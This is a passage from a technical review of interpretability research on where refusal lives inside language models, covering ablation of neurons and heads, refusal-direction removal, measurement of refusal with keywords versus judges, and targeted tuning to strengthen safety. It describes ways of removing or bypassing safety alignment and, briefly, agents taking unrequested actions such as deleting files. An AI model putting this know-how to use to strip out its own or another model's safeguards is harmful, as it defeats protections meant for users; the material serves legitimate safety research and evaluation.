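A ranking is useful by itself for deciding what to test. Nadaf's attributions took about 10 seconds per pair of answers, while patching all 64 blocks took about half an hour, and the time saved is far greater for neurons. Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) used attribution only for this purpose in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, which studied defences that lower one risk, such as harmful answers, but raise another, such as leaks of private data. They used attribution to pick candidate MLP neurons for each risk, then changed their activations in both directions and kept the neurons with opposite effects on the two risks. Restoring these neurons' pre-defence activations partly reversed the unwanted increase. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* also had to re-rank its candidates by their measured effects.

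Researchers who ablate only the highest-ranked components will find any that the ranking wrongly included, but they may never test the ones it wrongly left out. Ablating a sample of low-ranked components as well would give some idea of how much the ranking misses.

Statements about direct contributions don't need an ablation test either. Simple arithmetic can show that a head adds 2 to the projection onto the refusal direction on some prompt, but it doesn't show whether the projection would fall by 2 without the head.

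Claims about where refusal is located need to be tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, 44% of the top LRP rows for hate were in the last third of the layers, while 40% of the top integrated gradients rows were in the first third. A researcher with only the LRP list could conclude that refusal is determined in late layers, and one with only the integrated gradients list could conclude that it is determined in early layers. Pruning, editing or protecting components based on a ranking alone is equally risky, as the damage from ablating Wanda's lowest-ranked rows shows.

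Testing a method on one model is not enough to validate it for others. In the two smallest Llama models that Eswar and colleagues edited, integrated gradients installed more refusal than LRP in nine of ten comparisons. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, it did so in only about half of the comparisons.

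## Whether ablation changes the judgement of harm, the refusal or only its wording

When ablating a set of components lowers the refusal rate, it may be unclear what the ablation removed. The model may no longer recognise that a request is harmful, or it may recognise the harm and answer anyway. It may still decline, but without the stock phrases that a keyword count detects. Or it may be too damaged to write a sensible answer.

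The refusal rate cannot separate these outcomes. In an invented example, four models each receive 100 harmful requests before and after ablation, and the number of answers with a refusal phrase falls from 90 to 30 in each model.

| Model | Refusal phrase present | Judge: declines | Judge: gives harmful help | Calls the request harmful when asked | Score on a knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
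| Intact | 90 | 92 | 4 | 95 | 70% |
| No longer recognises harm | 30 | 31 | 63 | 40 | 69% |
| Recognises harm, does not refuse | 30 | 31 | 63 | 94 | 69% |
| Declines in other words | 30 | 88 | 7 | 95 | 70% |
| Broken | 30 | 9 | 3 | 11 | 24% |

A judge that reads whole answers would detect that one model still declines and that the broken model gives almost no harmful help, but it could not distinguish between the two models that comply. To do that, researchers have to ask each model about the request or examine its hidden states. The difference matters for defence because a developer can still monitor a harm signal inside a model that has stopped refusing, if the signal remains.

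### Recognising harm without refusing

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found a harmfulness direction in the residual stream that is distinct from the refusal direction. Steering along the harmfulness direction could make a model interpret harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgement of harm. *HARC* (2026) computes both directions as differences of means, but computes the harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's instruction instead of at the formatting tokens that follow.

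Asking a model about harm is an imperfect test of its judgement, because the model may refuse to answer. In one such test, the model had to reply "No" or "Certainly". Without this requirement, a steered model sometimes ignores the question and refuses, according to a comment under the forum post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*.

When Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from OLMo-3, the refusal rate fell from 25% to zero, but the model's moral judgement score barely changed (0.73 compared with 0.75). A linear probe still identified moral content perfectly. The model seems to recognise harm without refusing, although the intact model refused so rarely that the test covers only a small change in behaviour. The result may not apply to other model families, because patching experiments suggested that refusal depends on a narrow harm signal in OLMo-3 but on broader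 moral content in Llama.

Probes can also mislead, because a low score can reflect unfamiliar wording. Kwon trained a probe on AdvBench requests, where it gave harmful prompts an average score of 0.97. On unsafe XSTest requests, which are phrased differently, the average was only 0.49. Researchers should therefore compare scores for the same prompts before and after ablation.

### Attention blocks detect harm and MLP blocks promote refusal

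If some components recognise harm and others produce the refusal, the effect of an ablation should depend on which ones it removes. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) looked for this division in 18 pairs of base and instruct models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

Weng and colleagues measured recognition by training a linear probe on each block's output to tell harmful from harmless prompts. Attention outputs gave a higher average AUC than MLP outputs in all 36 models, with the largest gap in early layers. To measure refusal, they converted the residual stream into logits at every depth, as if it had reached the end of the network. From these logits they computed a refusal score that compares refusal tokens with compliance tokens. A block's "refusal writing" is the change in this score when the block adds its output. They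 subtracted the average change on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones, so a block that raises the score by the same amount on every prompt gets zero. Summed over layers, MLP blocks wrote more refusal than attention blocks in all 18 instruct models, mostly near the end of the network.

The base models could already separate harmful from harmless prompts, and alignment training did not consistently improve this. But training increased the MLP blocks' contribution to refusal in all 18 pairs of base and aligned models. The last quarter of the layers accounted for a median of 23% of the positive MLP contributions before training and 64% afterwards. These changes in the MLP blocks could explain why Llama-2-chat kept refusing when Zhou and colleagues gave it the base model's attention weights.

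To test whether the two stages are connected, Weng and colleagues copied the outputs of selected attention blocks from a harmful prompt into the run on a matched harmless prompt, which raised the refusal score. They then repeated this while resetting selected later MLP blocks to their original outputs, and measured how much of the rise disappeared. The table gives results with reasoning switched off. A GPT-based judge counted the refusals.

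| Model | Rise removed by resetting selected MLP blocks | Rise removed by resetting random later MLP blocks | Refusals of 100 harmless prompts: intact | Attention patched | MLP blocks also reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 49% | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 30% | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemma4-12B | 82% | 74% | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19% | – | 29 | 29 | 31 |

In the first three models, much of the attention blocks' effect passes through later MLP blocks. In a further test on 50 held-out pairs of prompts, resetting selected MLP blocks removed 27 to 83% of the effect, while resetting the attention blocks in the same layers removed at most 19%. But in Gemma, resetting random MLP blocks removed almost as much of the effect as resetting the selected ones, so the pathway is not confined to a few blocks, though the experiment used only one random set per model. In Qwen3.5-9B,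 the patch did not change how often the model refused. With reasoning switched on, the patch had little effect in any of the three models tested.

The refusal score depends on a fixed list of tokens, so a late MLP block that merely favoured "I'm sorry" over another way of declining would also score highly. The judged answers show that the patches changed real refusals in some models, but the layer-by-layer comparison can't separate the decision to refuse from its wording.

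This division suggests that removing late neurons, such as the 50 that Liu and colleagues found in Qwen3-4B, should leave the model's ability to recognise harm largely intact, while disrupting early heads could remove it. Weng and colleagues worked with whole blocks, so their experiments do not test either prediction.

### Heads that still signal harm

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* found a related division among attention heads. The researchers traced the refusal direction back through the heads of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B and compared each head's contribution on harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and disguised versions of those requests that it answered. In each model, about 20 heads, mostly in early layers, contributed less when the disguise worked, while another 17 to 19, mostly in middle layers, contributed more. The models therefore complied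 while some heads still signalled harm.

A detector that reads a broad set of harm signals identified harmful prompts better than the models' own refusals did. Its average F1 score, which penalises both missed harmful prompts and false alarms, was 0.89 in Llama-3-8B and 0.85 in Gemma-2B, compared with 0.80 and 0.47 for the refusals. Removing the heads that kept signalling harm lowered the average size of middle-layer head activations by only 18% in Llama-2 and 14% in Llama-3, so other components probably sustain the signal too.

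The evidence that the models remained intact is weaker. The intervention on early heads stopped most refusals, but the researchers judged coherence from sample answers and left capability benchmarks to later work. In one sample, Llama-3 was asked to get around a safety filter and wrote a guide to using the filter. It did not refuse, but it seems to have misread the request.

The researchers also left out MLP blocks, which are nonlinear. A head's output is linear in the values it copies, so it can be attributed exactly once the attention weights are fixed. The researchers acknowledge that MLP blocks might convert the harm signal into refusal, the role that Weng and colleagues reported four months later. The study can therefore show that changing a few heads is enough to stop refusal, but not that heads matter more than neurons.

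### Safety neurons in vision-language models

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured directly how much of a fall in refusal is only a change of wording. They studied ten vision-language models, which accept both images and text and have 2 to 32 billion parameters. Their "neurons" are single coordinates in the outputs of $W_{\text{gate}}$, $W_{\text{up}}$ and the attention blocks, but the safety neurons they found for text were concentrated in the MLP gates of the middle layers.

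Li and colleagues began the search with linear probes. They labelled each prompt by what the model did, keeping harmful requests that it refused and harmless ones that it answered. They hoped the probes would then identify the refusal mechanism instead of harmful content. But the labels have the same weakness as those of Yin and colleagues, since every refused prompt was harmful and every answered one was harmless. The probes reduced about a million candidates to around 2,000 per model.

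Next came a causal test of up to 500 candidates. For each one, the researchers replaced its activation with its average on harmless prompts and measured the fall in the probability of a refusal-opening token, averaged over 250 harmful prompts. They compared this fall, $\overline{\Delta P}_n$, with the falls for 300 control neurons drawn from similar layers:

$$Z_n = \frac{\overline{\Delta P}_n - \mu_{\text{control}}}{\sigma_{\text{control}}}$$

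For example, if patching control neurons lowers the probability by 0.001 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002, a neuron that lowers it by 0.011 has a $Z$ of 5. At the usual 5% level, about 25 of 500 irrelevant neurons would pass by chance. Li and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sets a stricter threshold so that irrelevant neurons should make up no more than about 5% of those accepted.

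They then fixed all accepted neurons at their harmless averages and repeated the whole search, for three rounds in total. This can expose backup neurons, like the dormant features that took over in the experiments of Prakash and colleagues. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons. Across models, the first round found only 38 to 78% of the final set. But some of the later neurons may not be backups, and the first round may have left them out only because it was limited to 500 candidates.

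The final sets contained 48 to 130 neurons, at most about 0.01% of the total. Ablating them together lowered judged refusal by 9 to 33 percentage points on held-out prompts from the same sources, and by 2 to 21 points on a separate collection, Do-Not-Answer. MMLU accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models tested. However, the controls apply to single neurons, and Li and colleagues do not report a comparison with jointly ablating a random set of the same size.

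The same search on harmful images, each paired with a neutral question, found at most nine neurons per model. Ablating these had no consistent effect on new images, while ablating the text neurons lowered refusals of harmful images by 20 points on average. Li and colleagues conclude that refusal of harmful text is localised and that any equivalent for images is diffuse. The difference may be partly because the models respond mainly to text. Most of them refused far more often when an image contained a written harmful request than when it showed a harmful scene.

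### The ratio of judged to keyword refusal

To separate a lost refusal from lost phrasing, Li and colleagues counted refusals twice. One count matched 17 stock phrases. For the other, GPT-4o read each answer and also counted warnings without usable harmful content, and evasive non-answers, as refusals. They then computed

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{fall in judged refusal}}{\text{fall in keyword refusal}}$$

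A ratio near 1 means the model lost about as many actual refusals as stock phrases. A ratio near zero means the phrases disappeared but the model still declined. The table shows five of the ten models. The second set contains 472 harmful requests that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text.

| Model | Fall in keyword refusal, Do-Not-Answer | Fall in judged refusal, Do-Not-Answer | Ratio, Do-Not-Answer | Ratio, second set |
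|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 22.5 | 21.0 | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 21.5 | 15.0 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 17.0 | 8.0 | 0.47 | 1.88 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30.5 | 7.5 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.5 | 2.0 | 0.09 | 0.97 |

Across the ten models, the ratio ranged from 0.09 to 0.93 on Do-Not-Answer and from 0.09 to 1.88 on the second set. Qwen3.5-9B lost more refusals than Qwen3-VL-2B by keyword count, but only about a third as many by the judge's count. In Gemma-4-31B, ablation seemed to change little except the wording on one set but the refusal itself on the other, so a model's ratio can differ between sets. Li and colleagues describe eight of the ten models as losing refusals, not just phrases, on the second set. Those eight include ratios as low as 0.37, where the judge's count fell by less than half as much as the keyword count.

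The method of selecting neurons may explain some of the low ratios. The causal test measured the probability of tokens that begin a refusal, so a neuron that only promotes a stock opening would pass it.

The ratio can also fail to distinguish a model that no longer recognises harm from one that recognises it but does not refuse. In the invented example above, it is 1.02 for both. It is 0.07 for the model that declines in other words. For the broken model it is 1.38, so a high ratio could also come from general damage, though this is unlikely for GLM, whose perplexity rose by only 0.8%. A ratio above 1 can also arise if the intact model often refused in words missing from the list, or if the ablated model adds a stock disclaimer to a harmful answer.

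### Refusal without the usual phrases

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, found a similar gap in Gemma-2-9B when they ablated 250 sparse autoencoder features linked to questions about the model itself, such as requests for its system prompt. The refusal rate measured by phrase matching fell from 100% to 35%. By a model judge's labels, however, outright refusals fell only from 65% to 40%, while deflections rose from 35% to 50%, so Gemma still withheld the information in about 90% of its answers. Ablating random features did not change the refusal rate. The test used at most 20 prompts of each kind, so the percentages are rough.

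Adding the direction for harmful content to ten requests about the model itself changed the wording of the responses but mostly preserved the refusals. Safety-related expressions rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, and the model still refused more than 80% of the time. A random direction of the same size had no such effect.

String matching for keywords is least reliable on ablated models, which are the ones these studies need to measure. On answers to XSTest prompts, Joad and colleagues found that string matching agreed with human labels 90.0% of the time, compared with 96.3% for the classifier WildGuard. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared string matching with WildGuard before and after refusal removal, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Kappa fell from 0.73 in the original models to 0.40 in the ablated ones, whereas two language-model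 judges agreed with each other at 0.82. String matching gave results that were too high for some models and too low for others, so its errors nearly cancelled on average across 42 ablated models, but the typical error for a single model was 7 percentage points.

The phrase lists can also mislabel answers as refusals. One list reproduced in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) counts any answer containing "never" or "is not" as a refusal. Keyword scores for harm can make the opposite error. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) shows that a polite refusal can score 30 for harm because it mentions harm and illegality, while a dangerous answer without the listed words scores zero.

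### What a sound ablation test needs

The main measure should be a judge that reads the content of the answers, but judges make mistakes. *INSEP* (2026), a proposed defence against refusal removal, checked disagreements between a judge and a keyword matcher by hand and found 37 cases where the judge had wrongly recorded a refusal for *INSEP*'s own model. In one, the model had begun to give the harmful instructions. For a second defence, the keyword matcher missed evasive replies that the judge counted as refusals. A sample of disagreements is therefore worth reading by hand.

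Kwon counts an ablation as selective only if it turns refusals into coherent harmful answers without comparable damage to benign behaviour. Researchers should check open-ended answers to ordinary questions as well as multiple-choice tests. Capability tests matter especially for reasoning models. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that removing the refusal direction increased harmful compliance in all four reasoning models tested, but refusal was harder to separate from general ability than in ordinary chat models.

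Harmless prompts are necessary even when the aim is to weaken refusal, because they show whether an ablation affects harmful requests in particular. They matter more when the aim is to strengthen refusal. Over-refusal rose sharply after Eswar and colleagues' edits, for example. Harmless prompts also need their own measure, because a content-safety classifier would label a needless refusal "safe", as Nguyen and colleagues point out. They therefore used string matching for harmless prompts and a harm classifier for harmful ones.

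The random control should ablate components of the same type in the same layers, and researchers should repeat it with several random sets. They should select components on one set of prompts and test the ablation on another, preferably from a different source. In Gemma-4-31B, the ablation by Li and colleagues lowered judged refusal by 17.5 points on held-out prompts from the original sources but by only 2 points on Do-Not-Answer. Testing only on the original sources would have made the result seem to generalise much better than it does.

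None of these checks shows whether the model still recognises harm. To find out, researchers would have to ask the model directly about the request, or use a probe whose accuracy they have confirmed on similar prompts. Without either, results such as those of Xie and colleagues could mean that the model has stopped recognising harm or that it has only stopped refusing.

### Safety that refusal tests do not measure

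Most refusal tests stop after one answer, although a user can keep asking. *INSEP* followed up 163 evasive replies by asking the model to continue or by repeating the request. The model never gave a harmful answer on this second turn, though another model might have.

Refusal tests are also a poor measure of honesty, because a model can refuse every dangerous request and still invent facts or hide its mistakes when it answers a harmless one. Refusal and honesty may share some components, since removing the refusal direction also lowered TruthfulQA scores, but TruthfulQA does not test whether a model reports its own actions truthfully.

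In agent tasks, where a model uses tools over many steps, a harmless request can still lead to harm if the model takes a step that nobody asked for, such as deleting files or using a password without permission. AgentHarm, the benchmark used to test *SafeSeek*, consists of harmful requests to agents, so it mainly measures whether a model complies with them. Finding the components behind unauthorised actions would require a different safety score, because a refusal phrase may not be the right output at any point in the task.

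## Tuning or scaling only the identified components

A ranking can help a developer even if it misses part of the mechanism behind refusal. Training or amplifying only the highest-ranked heads and neurons has worked if the model then refuses more harmful requests and keeps its other abilities. Several groups have reported such gains since 2025. Showing that the ranking produced them is harder, because a model trained on refusals will usually refuse more often whichever weights the training changes.

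### From a ranking to a mask

Fine-tuning moves every weight a small step against the gradient of a loss $\mathcal{L}$, which here is usually the negative log-probability of a refusal given a harmful request. To train only the chosen components, researchers multiply the gradient by a mask $\Pi$, which is 1 for weights that belong to those components and 0 for all others:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big(\Pi \odot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big)$$

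where $\eta$ is the learning rate. For an MLP neuron, the mask can cover its two reading vectors, its output vector or all three. It freezes weights but not activations, since a frozen head still receives different inputs once an earlier neuron has changed.

The ranking could matter because it affects how selective the edit is. Suppose training changes the output vector of neuron $j$ by $\Delta w_j$. On a prompt $x$, the refusal score then changes by approximately

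$$\Delta S(x) \approx s_j(x)\; g(x)^{\top}\Delta w_j$$

where $s_j$ is the neuron's activation and $g$ the gradient of the score with respect to the residual stream. If $g^{\top}\Delta w_j$ is 2 on every prompt, a neuron with activation 3 on harmful prompts and 0.5 on harmless ones adds 6 to the score on the former and 1 on the latter. A neuron with activation 3 on both adds 6 everywhere and causes over-refusal. A ranking that favours neurons with different activations on the two kinds of prompt should therefore give cleaner edits, even if the intact model never used those neurons to refuse. Changes to reading vectors work differently, because they alter what the neuron responds to. A neuron that ignores harm can learn to detect it if the residual stream carries the signal.

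One could test the ranking by training an equally large random set of components in the same layers on the same data. If that model refused as many harmful requests as the model with the ranked components trained, and no more harmless ones, the ranking would have contributed nothing. Eswar and colleagues zeroed random rows in their layer-matched controls instead of training them. Those controls don't settle the question, because a zeroed row cannot adapt.

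### Training the selected neurons

SN-Tune, short for safety neuron tuning, applies this mask directly. Zhao and colleagues, who presented it at ICLR 2025, count any row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, including those in attention blocks. They score neuron $N$ on a harmful query $x$ by how far its removal moves the layer's output $h$:

$$\lVert h_{\setminus N}(x) - h(x)\rVert_2$$

A neuron counts as a safety neuron if its score exceeds a threshold on every harmful query in the set. For an MLP neuron, the score is the length of the vector it writes, $|s_j|\,\lVert w_j\rVert$. The formula doesn't account for refusal or harmless prompts, so a neuron that is active on all text could be selected. Even so, disabling the selected neurons, about 0.5% of the total, raised the rate of harmful answers in Llama-3-8B from 19.0% to 82.8%, while disabling random neurons raised it only to 21.9%.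 MMLU accuracy fell by 2.6 points with the selected neurons disabled and by 2.1 with the random ones disabled.

Zhao and colleagues tuned on only 50 examples of refusals, in a single pass that took two to four minutes. The share of harmful answers, averaged over plain requests and three kinds of automated attack, fell from 65.5% to 2.0% in Llama-3-8B, from 70.8% to 4.5% in Mistral-7B and from 93.5% to 3.0% in Vicuna-13B. Circuit Breakers, a defence that trains a model to interrupt its own harmful outputs, reached 3.0%, 10.0% and 5.3% respectively. MMLU accuracy rose slightly in all three models after SN-Tune.

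However, the mask does not prevent damage to the model. When Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B for ten passes, harmful answers fell to zero, but so did its average score on capability tests. After three passes the capability score was at most 6.8, down from 29.8 before training. The main experiments don't measure over-refusal. Zhao and colleagues also disabled random neurons but did not tune them, so the gain does not show that the ranking mattered.

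RSN-Tune, a variant of SN-Tune, avoids tuning safety neurons that also score highly on Wikipedia text, in case later training on an ordinary task overwrites them. After fine-tuning on arithmetic, Llama-2-7B-chat gave harmful answers to 41% of requests without prior safety tuning, 38% with SN-Tune and 26% with RSN-Tune.

Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NeST*, select neurons by contrasting harmful and benign prompts. For each layer, they take the highest value that each coordinate of the $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ outputs reaches anywhere in the prompt, and train a linear probe on these values to recognise harmful prompts. They keep coordinates whose probe weight is positive and more than three standard deviations above the layer's average. Then they group coordinates that respond to similar prompts and train one shared update per group:

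$$W'_{:,i} = W_{:,i} + U_{:,c(i)}$$

where $W_{:,i}$ is the reading vector of coordinate $i$ and $c(i)$ its group. This leaves only 0.4 million numbers to train per model on average. The number of weights that change is larger, because each update applies to a whole group. Training every selected coordinate separately takes 5.3 million parameters, so the edit touches roughly 0.07% of the weights.

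The training data contain plain harmful requests paired with refusals, and an equal number of reasoning questions paired with helpful answers. The test prompts disguise their harmful intent. The table gives the share of harmful answers, averaged over ten text models from the Llama, Qwen, Phi and Gemma families. Here, LoRA adds a rank-one update to the feed-forward matrices without selecting neurons.

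| Method | Trained parameters, millions | WildJailbreak, judged by Qwen3Guard | WildJailbreak, judged by Llama Guard 3 | JailBreakV-28k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | – | 44.5% | 17.0% | 38.7% |
| All weights | 7,616.5 | 1.0% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| LoRA | 4.1 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 5.0% |
| Circuit Breakers, original settings | 29.3 | 27.1% | 14.1% | 28.1% |
| SN-Tune | 115.8 | 50.4% | 11.2% | 33.2% |
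| NeST | 0.4 | 1.1% | 3.9% | 1.5% |

NeST nearly matches training all weights, so a very small part of the network can learn the new behaviour. Its advantage over LoRA is large with one judge and half a percentage point with the other. SN-Tune did much worse in the retest than in its own paper, and by the main measure it left the models less safe than they were without tuning. But the retest may not match the original method. Behrouzi and colleagues don't describe how they trained SN-Tune, and in Phi-4-mini it updated about 16% of the parameters, far more than the share Zhao and colleagues report.

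Behrouzi and colleagues didn't tune random or layer-matched neurons either, so NeST's gain does not show that its probe found the right ones. The LoRA comparison doesn't replace that control, because LoRA changes all neurons in a matrix together rather than an equally small set. Varying the threshold hints that the exact choice of neurons may not matter much. Lowering it from three standard deviations to two, which admits neurons with a weaker link to harm, halved the rate of harmful answers to 0.54%, while raising it to four gave a rate of 3.7%. The added neurons may be relevant too, or training more weights may simply help.

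Neurons identified in a model can still be useful after other developers adapt it. Behrouzi and colleagues took ten fine-tuned versions of their models, for uses such as medicine and programming, and trained new updates for the neurons they had found in the originals. Harmful answers fell from 53.8% to 0.8%, but the study again had no random set of neurons for comparison.

Average accuracy fell by 0.9 points on GSM8K, 3.7 on MMLU and 4.9 on the science test ARC. The edited models refused only 0.9% of 500 harmless questions, but these came from the same dataset as the harmless training examples. They were also reasoning questions, which rarely resemble dangerous requests, so this is a lenient test of over-refusal.

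### Editing the lowest-ranked components

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, came closer to testing the ranking itself. They used EAP-IG with three steps to score channels of the down-projections $W_{\text{down}}$. Their safety score compares the model's next-token distribution $p$ with its average distributions for refusal and compliance:

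$$J = D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{refuse}}\,\|\,p) - D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{comply}}\,\|\,p)$$

As printed, $J$ falls when the model moves towards refusal, although the paper describes it as rising. The mistake doesn't affect the ranking, which uses the average of the absolute attributions. Taking absolute values is also less of a problem here than in an ablation test, because training can adjust each component in whichever direction helps.

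They kept the top 15% of channels in most cases, which is less than 5% of the model's parameters, and trained two copies of the model on the same harmful requests. One copy, $\theta^{+}$, learned to begin with a refusal and the other, $\theta^{-}$, with agreement. The edited model is

$$\theta' = \theta_0 + \alpha\,(\theta^{+} - \theta^{-})$$

where $\theta_0$ is the original model and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Subtracting the copies removes changes that both have in common, such as adapting to the style of the training text.

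The experiments covered six Llama and Gemma chat models and five categories of harm, using the same CAST prompts as Eswar and colleagues. In Llama-3.2-3B, refusal of crime requests rose from 25.4% to 80.4%, and refusal of harmless prompts rose from 0.6% to 1.8%. With unrestricted weight steering, which does the same arithmetic with LoRA updates in all linear layers, the model refused 80.8% of the crime requests but also 37.4% of the harmless prompts. Adding a steering vector to the residual stream caused more over-refusal, between 22.2% and 68.0% across the models. Restricting the edit evidently helped, but restricting it to down-projections might have been enough without any ranking.

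To check the ranking, Kasliwal and colleagues repeated the edit using the lowest-ranked channels in two models. Each cell in the table gives the refusal rate on harmful requests, followed by the rate on harmless ones.

| Category | Gemma-3-4B, highest-ranked | Gemma-3-4B, lowest-ranked | Llama-3.2-3B, highest-ranked | Llama-3.2-3B, lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 88.2% / 1.2% | 91.0% / 12.8% | 80.4% / 1.8% | 91.2% / 23.8% |
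| Hate | 86.4% / 1.0% | 89.2% / 1.6% | 79.2% / 1.0% | 59.0% / 1.2% |
| Health | 47.2% / 1.0% | 82.8% / 36.4% | 34.4% / 3.4% | 21.0% / 1.3% |
| Legal | 24.4% / 2.8% | 82.0% / 37.6% | 27.8% / 4.8% | 7.6% / 0.2% |
| Sexual content | 93.8% / 4.6% | 84.6% / 15.4% | 52.0% / 6.2% | 12.8% / 1.0% |

Training the channels ranked least relevant can make a model refuse much more often. In five of the ten comparisons, it increased refusal of harmful requests more than training the highest-ranked channels did, though in four of those five it also caused far more over-refusal. If the channels correspond to MLP neurons, we would expect this result when the low-ranked neurons are about equally active on harmful and harmless prompts.

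Editing the highest-ranked channels did better on both measures in only two cases, sexual content in Gemma and hate in Llama. On crime, it led to slightly fewer refusals of harmful requests but much less over-refusal, which favours the ranking. But for health and legal requests in both models, and sexual content in Llama, one edit produced more refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Those pairs of edits could lie on the same trade-off curve, and changing $\alpha$ might make their results match. It would be fairer to adjust each edit until both edited models refused the same share of harmful requests, and then compare over-refusal. A random set of channels would also be a better control than the lowest-ranked set, which may be unusually unsuitable for editing.

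Capability losses were small in Gemma-3-4B, at most 0.9 points on MMLU and 1.8 on GSM8K, but Llama-3.2-3B lost 6.0 points on MMLU after the crime edit. The edits also changed refusal outside the categories they were trained on. On SORRY-Bench, a separate set of harmful requests, Gemma's crime edit raised refusal of legal requests from 20% to 80%. All results come from one random seed.

### Scaling what components write

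A researcher can also multiply a component's whole output by a constant instead of changing its weights individually. A constant above 1 amplifies the component's contribution on both harmful and harmless prompts. In the invented model from earlier, two heads each contribute 4 to the refusal score on harmful prompts and 1 on harmless ones, and 3 is subtracted from the total. Doubling both heads raises the score from 5 to 13 on harmful prompts and from −1 to 1 on harmless ones, so the model refuses both.

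Pan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *NeuronTune*, try to avoid this by learning a separate factor for each neuron while the weights stay frozen. To find safety neurons, they record an MLP neuron's activation $v_q$ on a harmful question alone and $v_{pq}$ on the same question with adversarial text. They then compute integrated gradients of the probability $P$ of a safe answer as the activation moves from one value to the other. Only one neuron moves at a time, so by completeness the score is

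$$C = P(v_{pq}) - P(v_q)$$

A neuron scores highly if its response to the adversarial text makes the safe answer more likely. A similar procedure with harmless questions and good answers identifies utility neurons. Two nested rounds of optimisation then tune the factors for both groups. The inner round adapts a copy of the factors to one batch of safety and utility examples, and the outer round adjusts the originals so that the adapted copy also does well on other examples.

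In Llama-3.1-8B, Pan and colleagues scaled 500 safety neurons and 1,500 utility neurons, together about 0.4% of the model's MLP neurons. Refusal of adversarial prompts from SafeEdit rose from 10.8% to 49.7%, over-refusal of ordinary instructions rose from 2% to 3%, and MMLU accuracy fell from 64.4% to 60.9%. DINM, which edits weights within a single layer, reached 42.7% on SafeEdit with 4% over-refusal and an MMLU score of 62.0%, so selecting neurons across the network gave only a modest improvement. With 2,000 safety neurons and 500 utility neurons, refusal on SafeEdit reached 83.7%, but the text became much more repetitive. On AdvBench and TruthfulQA, a score combining refusal with text variety was 0.822, barely above the original model's 0.818.

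When one of the paper's ablation experiments removes the neuron selection, refusal on SafeEdit falls to 8.5%, slightly below the unmodified model's rate. This drop doesn't show that the ranking mattered, because the paper doesn't say what replaced the selected neurons. It would be good evidence for the ranking if the factors had acted on an equally large random set of neurons.

*From Detection to Refusal* describes a scaling method that needs no training. It follows a 2025 workshop paper by the same researchers, Chu, Sun and Weng, on finding and editing key heads. To rank detection heads, they use pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a word makes the request harmful. The score measures how much more attention the last token pays to that word in the harmful version:

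$$D_h = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\big(A_h^{\text{harmful}}(t) - A_h^{\text{neutral}}(t)\big)\right]$$

where $T$ is the set of positions at which the prompts differ and $A_h(t)$ the attention from the last token to position $t$. Refusal heads and safety neurons are those that write most along the refusal direction. The edit permanently enlarges the outputs of the top 3% of detection heads and the top 3% of refusal heads, and in some models the top 1% of neurons too. For each model, the researchers chose the combination that had worked best in an earlier test, then generated new attacks against the edited weights.

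| Model | Safe answers under attack, before and after | Refusal of borderline harmless prompts, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77%, 98% | 38.8%, 45.3% | 66.6%, 63.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 53%, 87% | 69.4%, 64.2% | 47.6%, 43.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 36%, 62% | 31.6%, 48.3% | 59.1%, 55.8% |
| Guanaco-7B | 10%, 18% | 19.7%, 26.2% | 33.8%, 33.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30%, 70% | 18.8%, 28.0% | 74.0%, 71.3% |
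| Qwen3-4B | 53%, 83% or 89% | 26.1%, 35.9% | 72.6%, 69.2% |

The gains are substantial in every model except Guanaco, though the paper gives two different results for the edited Qwen3-4B. Separately, a person rated 100 answers without knowing which model had written each one, and judged 94% of the edited models' answers safe, compared with 68% of the original models'.

Over-refusal rose in five of the six models. The researchers call the changes marginal, but the edited Mistral refuses about 50% more borderline harmless prompts than the original. The method also works only within a narrow range. Amplifying more heads, or amplifying them more strongly, often brought the share of safe answers close to zero. Some of this drop may be due to incoherent text, which Llama Guard, the judge here, often labels unsafe.

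The researchers also compared scaling the components with adding the refusal direction to the whole residual stream. Across Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-4B, an average of 83% of answers were safe when they added the direction and 98% when they scaled the components. This favours acting on components, although the result may depend on how strongly they added the direction. They used random heads and neurons as a control for ablation but not for scaling. Scaling up random components from the same layers might also have made the models more cautious, so the safety gain is not evidence for the ranking.

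### Holding neurons at their harmful values

An adversarial prompt can still suppress a scaled neuron, because scaling has no effect when the neuron's activation is zero. *Tripwire* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes selected neurons at the values they usually take on harmful prompts, to try to trigger the refusal behaviour that the model learned during alignment training.

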